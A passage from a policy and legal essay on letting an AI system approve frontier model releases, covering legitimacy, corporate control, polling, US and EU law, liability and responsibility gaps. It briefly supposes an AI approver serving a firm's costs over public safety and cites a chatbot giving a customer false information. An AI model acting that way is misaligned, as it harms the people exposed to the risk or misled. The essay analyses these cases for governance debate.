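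This argument applies only to states, since a private company doesn't get its authority to release products from a legislature's purposes. If a law gave a public agency the power to approve models, and the agency handed that job to an AI system, the argument would apply in full.

### Explanations that the powerful owe

Lazar's argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) can apply to companies. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Anyone who holds it must use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it. Using it in the right way means following known limits and rules, and letting people challenge decisions and replace those who make them. The right to govern others comes from democratic authorisation. Competence secures only the good ends,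 and Lazar thinks people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

He then argues that people can't authorise or restrain what they can't see, so those who govern must be able to explain themselves well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they are acting properly and with authority. They owe this mainly to the whole political community, not just to the people a decision hurts.

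Private power has to meet these standards when the stakes are high and the power governs people. Lazar uses "governing" to mean settling, applying and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. The stakes of an acceptance decision are high enough, but it is less clear that the decision governs anyone. A company that decides which requests its chatbot will refuse governs its users, but a factory that might explode endangers its neighbours without governing them. Still, where no public standard exists, a company that decides how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable sets the standard for everyone exposed to that risk, which is normally a government's job. That seems close enough to governing for Lazar's argument to apply.

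His argument doesn't rule out an AI approver. He doesn't ask citizens to understand how a model works internally, and he accepts that explaining the whole decision system may sometimes be as good as explaining each decision. A company would have to show what rules its approver applies, what evidence it uses, whether a small change in the evidence would reverse the verdict, and which people influenced the result. It would also need a record that traces the approver's authority, step by step, back to the public. An AI company could produce all of this except the record of authority, which it can't produce for its human approvers either.

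Lazar also answers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when lives are at stake. Most people would choose a more effective drug over one that doctors can explain better. He replies that trials have verified the drug, that patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients want the same thing. Nobody can run a trial on catastrophes, and the company gains from approval whether or not the public does. Even if the AI approver is accurate, as the accountability argument assumes, the public may have no way to confirm it.

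A critic could reply that a secretive AI approver might have the right to decide, just as a government might be legitimate even if ordinary observers can't tell that it is. But the people at risk would have no more reason to accept the approver's authority than a stranger's.

### Who authorised the people who decide now?

The best reply to all three arguments is that they also count against today's human approvers. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows who has the final say over the people who approve its models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. Public investors will split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. According to the filing, they "generally will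 not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Their votes would decide how the founders' share is voted only if the founders couldn't reach a majority. The arrangement ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the directors, so the founders' stake helps elect only the rest. The trust's share carries no right to profits and has no expiry date. One of the trust's five seats is empty, and the four trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They limit what the founders can do, but no electorate chose them. People endangered by a release can get a vote only by buying shares, and their votes will almost never change the outcome.

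Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has had the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Anthropic's trust has less power over its company's board because it picks only most of the directors, and the public elects neither the foundation nor the trust.

So nobody can defend the current human approvers by saying that the public authorised them. But this doesn't give an AI approver any right to decide, just as replacing the retired engineer with a better one would not have given anyone the right to open the bridge.

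### Does an AI approver make the problem worse?

An AI approver would inherit the lack of authorisation from the company that installed it. It could still make matters better or worse in other ways:

| | Chief executive and officer | AI approver in the same company |
|---|---|---|
| Did the public authorise it? | No | No |
| Who can remove it? | The directors, or the chief executive in the officer's case | The directors or the chief executive |
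| Can outsiders find out how much risk it tolerates? | Only from the written policy and past decisions | Yes, if the company publishes its instructions and lets people test it |
| Can it defy the company? | Yes, and it can resign and speak to the press | Only as far as its training and instructions allow |
| For how many companies does it decide? | One | Possibly many |

If most AI companies rented the same reviewing model, the team that wrote its instructions would in effect choose *w* for all of them, whereas chief executives deciding separately might disagree. Lazar discusses a similar concentration of power in COMPAS, a program that helps American courts decide whom to detain before trial. In the past, people could influence such decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through the proper legislative and judicial channels, but the head of the firm that makes COMPAS can do so by telling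 its engineers which idea of fairness to use.

An AI approver could also make the value judgement public. Outsiders could give it hundreds of invented cases, vary the risks and benefits, and find the point at which it stops approving. If it accepts a release that saves 300 lives but refuses one that saves 250 at the same risk, its *w* lies between 2.5 and 3. People could then object to a specific number. Nobody could measure a chief executive's tolerance for risk so precisely, and he has good reason not to state it. An AI approver with secret instructions does make the problem worse, because the public loses this benefit and the AI replaces the only people who might have resigned in protest.

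### Whom does the public want to decide?

Polls in the autumn of 2026 suggest that Americans don't want AI companies to decide alone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% were opposed. Because the question mentioned this drawback, the answer is more informative than general support for safety would be.

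*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. If the question used those words, the result is unsurprising, since few people would side with the billionaires. The poll was conducted for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

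It is harder to say who should decide instead. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts, outside government and the industry, to regulate AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that people had little confidence in either political party to manage it. Neither an AI approver that a company owns and instructs nor the company's own officer would be independent in the way people seem to want.

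In the survey behind that report, eight in ten adults thought the US government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Human control could mean that a person must approve every model, or that elected politicians must be able to switch an AI approver off, and people who want the second might not insist on the first. Small changes in wording can also change such figures a lot. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls with differently worded questions and found that between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

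Even if a clear majority of the public supported AI approvers, that would not give an AI approver the right to decide. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) criticises theorists for confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. Someone who answers a poll hasn't authorised anybody, and she can't withdraw her answer if things go badly.

### Could a legislature authorise one in advance?

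Legislatures often give agencies the power to make dangerous decisions, so one could pass a law letting an AI system approve models. Lazar compares this kind of authorisation to consent. It has to be informed and public, and people have to be able to withdraw it. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of whom it picked. The next day none of them can prove their authority, so in effect the town has given them none. A law authorising an AI approver would have to identify the exact version of the system, set the level of risk it may accept, and require the government to publish the test results.

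The argument about public reasons adds two conditions. The legislature must justify introducing the system with reasons that citizens can examine, and people, not another machine, must hear any appeal against the system's verdicts.

An AI approver that met these conditions would have a better claim to decide than a chief executive whom no public body has authorised. Legitimacy is therefore a much stronger argument for public control over acceptance decisions than for a human approver. Legislators would rely on experts to tell them what they were authorising, which Danaher might object to, but they already do this when they license medicines and reactors. Danaher grants that such deference is normal, though he sees it as a compromise that people should escape if they can.

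The power to withdraw authorisation is necessary, but it may come too late. If the system approves two models a month and the legislature takes six months to act on a warning, the system will approve another 12 before it is stopped. Withdrawal wouldn't recall the models already approved, so the law would have to deal with those separately. Withdrawal could also become impossible in practice if the country had let its human experts move into other jobs and had nobody to take over, much as the warehouse workers can't find anything without the algorithm.

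An expiry date on the authorisation would help because the legislature would have to renew it instead of waiting for a reason to cancel it. An expiry date also makes sense because an approver that was accurate for last year's models may not be accurate for next year's. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) criticises the idea that people can solve alignment once and for all, and describes it as a challenge that changes with its surroundings.

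An expiry date doesn't help if a single approval leads to an irreversible catastrophe. For models that could cause one, the legislature would have to set its limits beforehand, perhaps by keeping those decisions for itself. It would also be deciding for people who never elected it. A dangerous model that escapes from a data centre in California can do harm in Kenya or Peru, and even a carefully written American law would give people there no more say than they have now.

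## What does the law require of the people behind an approval?

California, New York and the European Union all have laws on advanced AI models. None of them authorises an AI system to make an acceptance decision or forbids a company to use one for that purpose.

California has two relevant laws. AB 316 (2025) limits the excuses that a company can offer in court, and SB 53 (2025) makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles SB 53. The EU has its AI Act, a voluntary code of practice that goes with it, and a directive on liability for defective products. On 5 December 2026 they stood as follows:

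| Law | In force? | Must a human decide? | Must someone be named? | Who pays or is punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Since 1 January 2026 | No | No | The company, if the injured prove their case |
| SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Only if the company's own framework promises it | No | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework promises it | Three contacts for official inquiries | The company, up to $1 million at first and $3 million for later violations |
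| EU AI Act, human oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to overrule the system, but only in listed high-risk uses | The company using the system must assign competent people | The company |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | No | A representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere | The company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
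| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Not expressly | Executives and a board committee take on defined roles | The code has no penalties of its own |
| EU Product Liability Directive | From 9 December 2026 | No | No | The manufacturer, even without fault |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left the human-oversight requirements unchanged. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). Illinois has passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the laws of California and New York.

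### Must a human make the decision?

SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they review their risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that they do so. The law doesn't specify who makes the decision, but a company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined.

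If a company's framework promises that the chief executive and a responsible officer will decide, the company breaks the law by quietly leaving the decision to an AI system. It can legally make that change if it first revises the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the running example, directors who abolish a countersignature that their framework promised would have to tell the public, but they wouldn't need anyone's permission.

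The law is much weaker when a countersignature has become a formality. The officer who signs a 200-page assessment after four hours may be fully complying with the framework. If the company announced that she had examined the evidence, it might still break the rule against materially misleading statements, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. Staff who assess catastrophic risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large companies must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. These protections matter because the staff who work with the reviewing model are the people most likely to know that nobody checks its verdicts.

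The RAISE Act comes slightly closer to making developers name someone. From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. The statement lists three contacts, but they are there to receive inquiries from officials, and the state leaves their details out of the list it publishes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act. The regulator could arguably use that power to require developers to name whoever approved each model.

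Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It requires designers of high-risk systems to enable people to understand a system's limits, resist relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The rule covers uses such as hiring, policing and border control, as well as AI in certain regulated products, but it doesn't cover judging whether another AI model is safe enough to release. In most cases, the same article also forbids anyone to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but European legislators didn't write a similar requirement for approving models.

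The act does impose duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose this risk. The companies must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it meets these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

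Signatories to the code promise to go ahead with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. They also divide responsibility for those risks inside the company. In the arrangement the code treats as sufficient, a board committee or independent body oversees risk management, and executives who run research or products manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, who doesn't run those businesses, supports and monitors them. These roles are for people, but the code doesn't prevent them from relying on an AI system's verdict. However, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining how it decided to proceed, so it would have to disclose if an AI system had made the decision.

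Company law in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, also requires every director to be a natural person. But directors may delegate decisions, and no Delaware rule requires them to approve a model themselves.

### Can a regulator stop a release?

Under the two American frontier laws, no regulator can block a release because it thinks the model is unsafe. New York came close with the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, which prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced that version with a text modelled on California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that they also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, so a first violation can cost a company at most $1 million instead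 of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. SB 53 is itself a reduced version of a 2024 bill that California's governor vetoed, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* notes that it dropped several testing and safety requirements.

The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a company that doesn't comply. But a company doesn't need the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so the Commission normally takes no part in the decision to accept one. Overturning that decision later does little about harm the model causes soon after release.

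American senators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

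The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as would a House proposal covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed only the override, a company could no longer be legally required to keep even its own published promises.

### Who pays after a bad approval?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize companies for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and violations of their own frameworks. They don't compensate anyone, so people injured by the fatal release would need to rely on ordinary liability law. In California, a person is responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained when it considered AB 316. The injured would have to show that someone was careless and that this led to the harm.

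Under AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts reads this as a reversal of the old IBM slogan, so that the user must answer for the harm because the computer can't. In the running example, the company used both the released model and the reviewing model, so it can't use this defense for either.

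AB 316 removes one defense, but the company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person or company was at fault. In the running example, the claim that the harm was unforeseeable is weak because the safety assessment had considered the danger. But the company could also argue that it took proper care, since it used an AI judge more accurate than any human panel and the judge weighed the danger carefully. A jury might well agree, and AB 316 does not make a company liable if it took proper care.

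A clause in New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, leaves developers free to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a catastrophe. The clause creates no new defence, but a company's lawyers could argue that an AI system is such a factor.

Companies that rely only on human approvers might eventually breach their duty of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, although few other owners had fitted them. If AI reviewers become clearly better than people at finding dangerous models, a company that didn't consult one might be negligent, but that wouldn't be a reason to let the AI reviewer decide alone.

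**Vicarious liability** makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had expressly forbidden this but still had to pay. Likewise, the company pays if the officer was careless when she signed.

This leaves a gap when the approver is an AI system. If an employee overlooked a test result that any competent reviewer would have noticed, the company would have to pay for her negligence. But software isn't an employee, and the law doesn't treat it as capable of negligence, so anyone injured by the same mistake from an AI reviewer must find a person who was careless in choosing, testing or instructing the system. AB 316 doesn't close this gap, because removing a defence helps only someone who already has a claim.

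A court could close this gap by examining the care the company itself took. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Baker Botts also cites, an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. A company that had tested its reviewing model extensively would be harder to sue successfully than an airline that could show no tests.

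Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish cases where nobody is liable from cases where the wrong person is, such as the nearest human operator. Either can happen in the running example, depending on whether there is a countersignature. They suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care. Liability could also be partial. An engineer who noticed a weakness in the reviewing model might be liable for failing to report it, even if fixing it was somebody else's job. This would give people a reason to report doubts, but Custers and colleagues acknowledge that it might discourage innovation.

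**Strict liability** requires no carelessness. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts under it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner knew nothing about the shafts, but he had to pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. His position was much like that of directors who leave a judgement to a better-qualified reviewer. If this rule applied to the fatal release, the company would have to pay however accurate the reviewing model was and whether or not anyone signed. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but it is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as one.

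The EU's new directive applies strict liability to defective products and expressly includes software. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for a business's lost profits. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's European representative.

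Under the directive, a manufacturer generally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The better the reviewing model is, the more plausible it becomes that nobody could have found a flaw it missed. But this defence would fail if another method would have revealed the flaw, because the standard is the best knowledge available, not what one company's reviewer noticed.

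**Duties that cannot be delegated** don't give the argument against AI approvers what it needs, because a person with such a duty can still hand over the work while remaining responsible for it. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly three months earlier. She had no reason to suspect a problem, but the California Supreme Court held her liable because a driver can't pass on the duty to keep her brakes in order. Nobody expected her to repair them herself.

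*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) likewise lists accountability among the things that current governance instruments don't allow anyone to delegate. If courts treated accepting a model as a duty that can't be delegated, a company could let an outside firm's AI system decide but would still be liable for that firm's carelessness. It probably wouldn't be liable for an error that involved no human carelessness, since the court in *Maloney* declined to make drivers strictly liable.

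The company usually pays the damages. Injured people could also sue the officer, but California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer in doing their jobs. Directors have a separate duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of an ice-cream maker to proceed after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. A board that installed an AI approver and never asked how it was performing would be exposed to a similar suit. But such suits are hard to win, and any damages go to the company rather than the people it injured.

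### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability makes companies careful only up to the amount they can lose. For example, a hypothetical firm worth $50 billion whose new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm could lose at most $50 billion.

society's expected loss = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

firm's expected loss = at most 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

A precaution costing $200 million would remove the risk. Society would gain a net $800 million, but the firm would lose a net $150 million, so the firm has no financial reason to take the precaution. Strict liability doesn't change this, because the calculation already assumes that the firm always has to pay. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm stood to lose at least $200 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term from a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

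The fines are far too small to make up the difference. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A $1 million penalty is 0.1% of that $1 billion, and at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

A more accurate approver doesn't help either. If the firm tells its AI approver to minimise the firm's own expected costs, the approver will recommend against the precaution even if it calculates the risk perfectly. A human officer might refuse to go along because she cares about the people at risk, but then her conscience protects them more than the law does.

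### Can the law make up the difference?

**Compulsory insurance** would make a company pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. If the company had to insure against the first $300 billion of harm, a fair premium would be $300 million (0.001 × $300 billion). Taking the precaution would save the company that premium, so the precaution would now be worth buying. The insurer would also have a reason to question the safety assessment and could refuse cover before the release.

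But insurers would have to price a disaster that has never happened. Like the firm, an insurer can lose only what it owns, so one that would go bankrupt long before paying $300 billion has the same reason to ignore the worst cases. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and, since the 1970s, to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The act caps the industry's liability at roughly the total of the two, about $16 billion. A similar cap for AI would leave the public with most of the trillion-dollar risk.

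The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's main proposal is **punitive damages for near misses**. Courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company, so he would have them charge for the risk earlier, after a smaller accident reveals it. In the example, liability fails to cover $950 million of society's expected loss. If the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first, an extra award of $9.5 billion after that accident would cover the gap ($950 million / 0.1). If the chance is only 1%, the award would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the firm is worth. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause smaller accidents first.

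Weil's proposal would also need changes in the law. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful company would not usually face them. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, but the proposed awards would depend on harm that didn't happen. Companies might respond by hiding near misses, which would undermine the incident reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

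**Personal liability** would put the approver's own money or liberty at risk. Executives could no longer treat penalties as a business expense, as they can when only the company is fined. But no individual's wealth would come close to covering the harm in the example, and companies would try to protect their executives with insurance or higher pay. The threat might also drive away the most careful candidates, because they understand the risk best. If only the person who signs were liable, the law would make the officer with four hours a moral crumple zone.

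Personal liability would also give companies a new reason to use an AI approver. If a human approver can go to prison for a bad decision and an AI approver can't, the easiest way for a company to protect its staff is to stop having a person sign off. Liability would therefore have to cover the people who chose the approver as well as the person who signs.

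## What procedure would keep someone answerable?

People can be held liable for a bad approval only if an inquiry can find out who decided what. A committee can make that impossible even when no AI is involved. Suppose the company gives the acceptance decision to three human reviewers. They vote separately on two questions, and the model passes if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

| Reviewer | Were the tests valid? | Were the results good? | Should the model pass? |
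|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The model passes, although two of the three reviewers would reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the model then does harm, B can truthfully say that she thought the results were bad, and C that he thought the tests were invalid.

If the panel votes on a third question, it can even approve a model that none of its members would accept. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes a hiring committee whose three members each doubt the candidate on a different criterion. The candidate wins the vote on each criterion two to one and gets the interview, although all three members oppose it. The panel would approve a model in the same way if the third question were whether the company could monitor the model after release, and each reviewer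 doubted a different point.

A direct vote on the model would prevent this, but it could leave the panel without a consistent reason for its decision. In the table, the panel would reject the model even though a majority held that the tests were valid and a majority held that the results were good. It would be safer to require a model to win both the direct vote and the separate votes on tests and results. It would also be safer to keep a record of each reviewer's reasons, because an inquiry has to question individuals such as B and C rather than a majority.

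The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a procedure like this can leave nobody responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reply that the members could have voted against their beliefs. B could have stopped the model by calling the tests invalid, so she shares responsibility for letting it pass. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that, if such votes are acceptable, someone is always responsible under this procedure and every similar one where each criterion always counts in the same direction. But a safety review that relies on experts misreporting their findings would produce a record nobody could trust, so a reviewer who opposes a release needs an honest way to stop it.

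### Must one person have the whole decision?

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, work out which procedures always leave someone responsible. As in the proof about chains of delegation, a person is responsible for an outcome if at some point she could have guaranteed the opposite. In one of their examples, launching an American nuclear missile requires an order from the President and then two officers turning their keys at the same moment. If the missile launches, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If one officer refuses, nobody is responsible for the missile not launching, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

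They prove that a procedure for a yes-or-no decision avoids such gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, at some point one person can settle the matter either way. It need not be the same person each time. A dean who can decide a question himself or pass it to a committee is responsible for whatever the committee decides. The committee's members are not responsible, because none of them can guarantee a result with one vote in a secret ballot. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who can either decide about a model or leave the decision to an AI approver is responsible for every approval.

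A company might also want to avoid making several people responsible at once, since each can then blame the others. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that avoiding this also requires an elected dictatorship, at least when people act in turn and can see what the others have done. With only two people, one must hold all the power. So a company that requires two signatures has to accept that both signers will answer for an approval.

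These results are less discouraging for acceptance decisions than they sound, because they give a gap after a refusal the same weight as a gap after an approval. If the aim is to have someone responsible for every approval, giving one person a veto is enough, even if she can't approve a model alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, ask only who is responsible when a forbidden outcome occurs, and they find many nontrivial procedures that leave exactly one person responsible.

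In one of their examples, a dance team of two men and a woman will be disqualified unless the woman wears the same colour as one of the men. If the men choose their costumes first, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. But a fixed order doesn't always help. In many American states, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, so by this definition nobody is responsible for the execution. A company would have the same problem if stopping a release required both the officer and the board of directors to agree.

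Jiang and Naumov also prove that there is no efficient general way to check a procedure for gaps. But a computer can check a small procedure by going through every combination of choices. Ten people with one yes-or-no choice each can act in only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

The elected-dictatorship theorem holds only when there are two options. Naumov and Tao point out that it fails once people can also answer "maybe", because one person may then be able to rule out any particular outcome without being able to impose one. An acceptance procedure could use this by letting the officer send a model back for more tests.

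The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far. Naumov and Tao add that when they don't, a person is responsible only if they knew which action would prevent the outcome. It would be odd to hold a man responsible for drawing the short straw when he couldn't see which one was short. By this test, the officer with four hours is responsible for the release, which she knew she could stop, but not for the wrong judgement. To be responsible for the judgement, she would need more time and access to the data.

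Braham and van Hees reach a different result, which applies to decisions with at least three possible outcomes. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if that person helped to cause it and had an option less likely to do so. On that basis, no procedure can at once keep any one person from controlling the outcome, leave someone responsible for each feature of it, and make everyone who is responsible answer for the same features.

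Suppose a panel splits evenly between full release, limited release and no release, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of full release. The member who voted for limited release shares responsibility for the model's release, but not for the lack of limits. The chair is responsible for both. The proof assumes that the participants understand the situation, that all their options are reasonable, and that any feature of the outcome can matter. Braham and van Hees would rather divide responsibility this way than leave gaps or appoint a dictator, though they admit that it makes it harder to say how much responsibility each person bears. A company can reduce that problem by writing down the division before anything goes wrong.

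### Does a signature change what people do?

British banking offers the closest precedent for a responsible officer. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it hard to pin failures on anyone because committees had made the decisions. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that executives were sheltering behind an "accountability firewall", according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force since March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

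The worst cases can also be a criminal offence. Scottish Legal News' *Accountability for the reckless banker* explains that the offence covers a manager who agrees to a decision knowing it could make the bank fail, if the decision does cause the failure and the manager's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected.

One case under the regime resembles the officer's position. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without testing them properly. The fine was for how he checked, so a manager who had checked carefully would have had a defence even if the outcome had been just as bad.

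Most of the evidence that the regime changed conduct comes from surveys of the people it covers. About 95% of the firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority (2020) surveyed said it had a positive effect on individual behaviour, but banks have good reason to give their regulator a favourable answer. The banks' own trade association surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found more caution at the top and less sign of change further down, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Other banking rules also became stricter after the crisis, so even a real change in conduct might have had another cause.

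Evidence from interviews is more mixed. Some interviewees in Oxford Law Blogs (2024) described more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported that banks were already seeing less interest in senior jobs and more defensive behaviour. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns that firms may come to treat formal compliance with the regime as proof of a sound culture.

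By 2023, regulators had imposed only one penalty, worth a fraction of the manager's yearly pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2023). The regime may have deterred misconduct, or nobody may have enforced it, and we can't tell which from the number of penalties.

Regulators now want to make the system less demanding. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) puts the possible saving for firms at £229.9 million a year. The certification rules cover staff below the senior managers. For some senior roles, companies would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of seeking approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' fears that unsuitable people could be appointed.

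The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They declare that they have read it, that they know of nothing materially false in it, and that they have assessed the controls that produce its figures. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

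The declaration about controls matters because it is hard to prove what an executive knew. Prosecutors first tested the criminal provision against Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth during a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An officer who relied on an AI approver could offer a similar defense, probably with better reason. That defense would be harder to make if she had also certified that she had tested the checks behind the AI's decision.

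Sarbanes-Oxley seems to have changed behaviour, but not entirely for the better. In 2008, the accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies manipulated their accounts less after the act but did more to raise their reported profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The scandals that led to the act, and parts of it other than the signature requirement, may explain some of the shift. Still, the finding suggests that people will move a problem to decisions they don't have to sign for. An AI company might do so by making important choices, such as which tests to run, before the formal acceptance decision.

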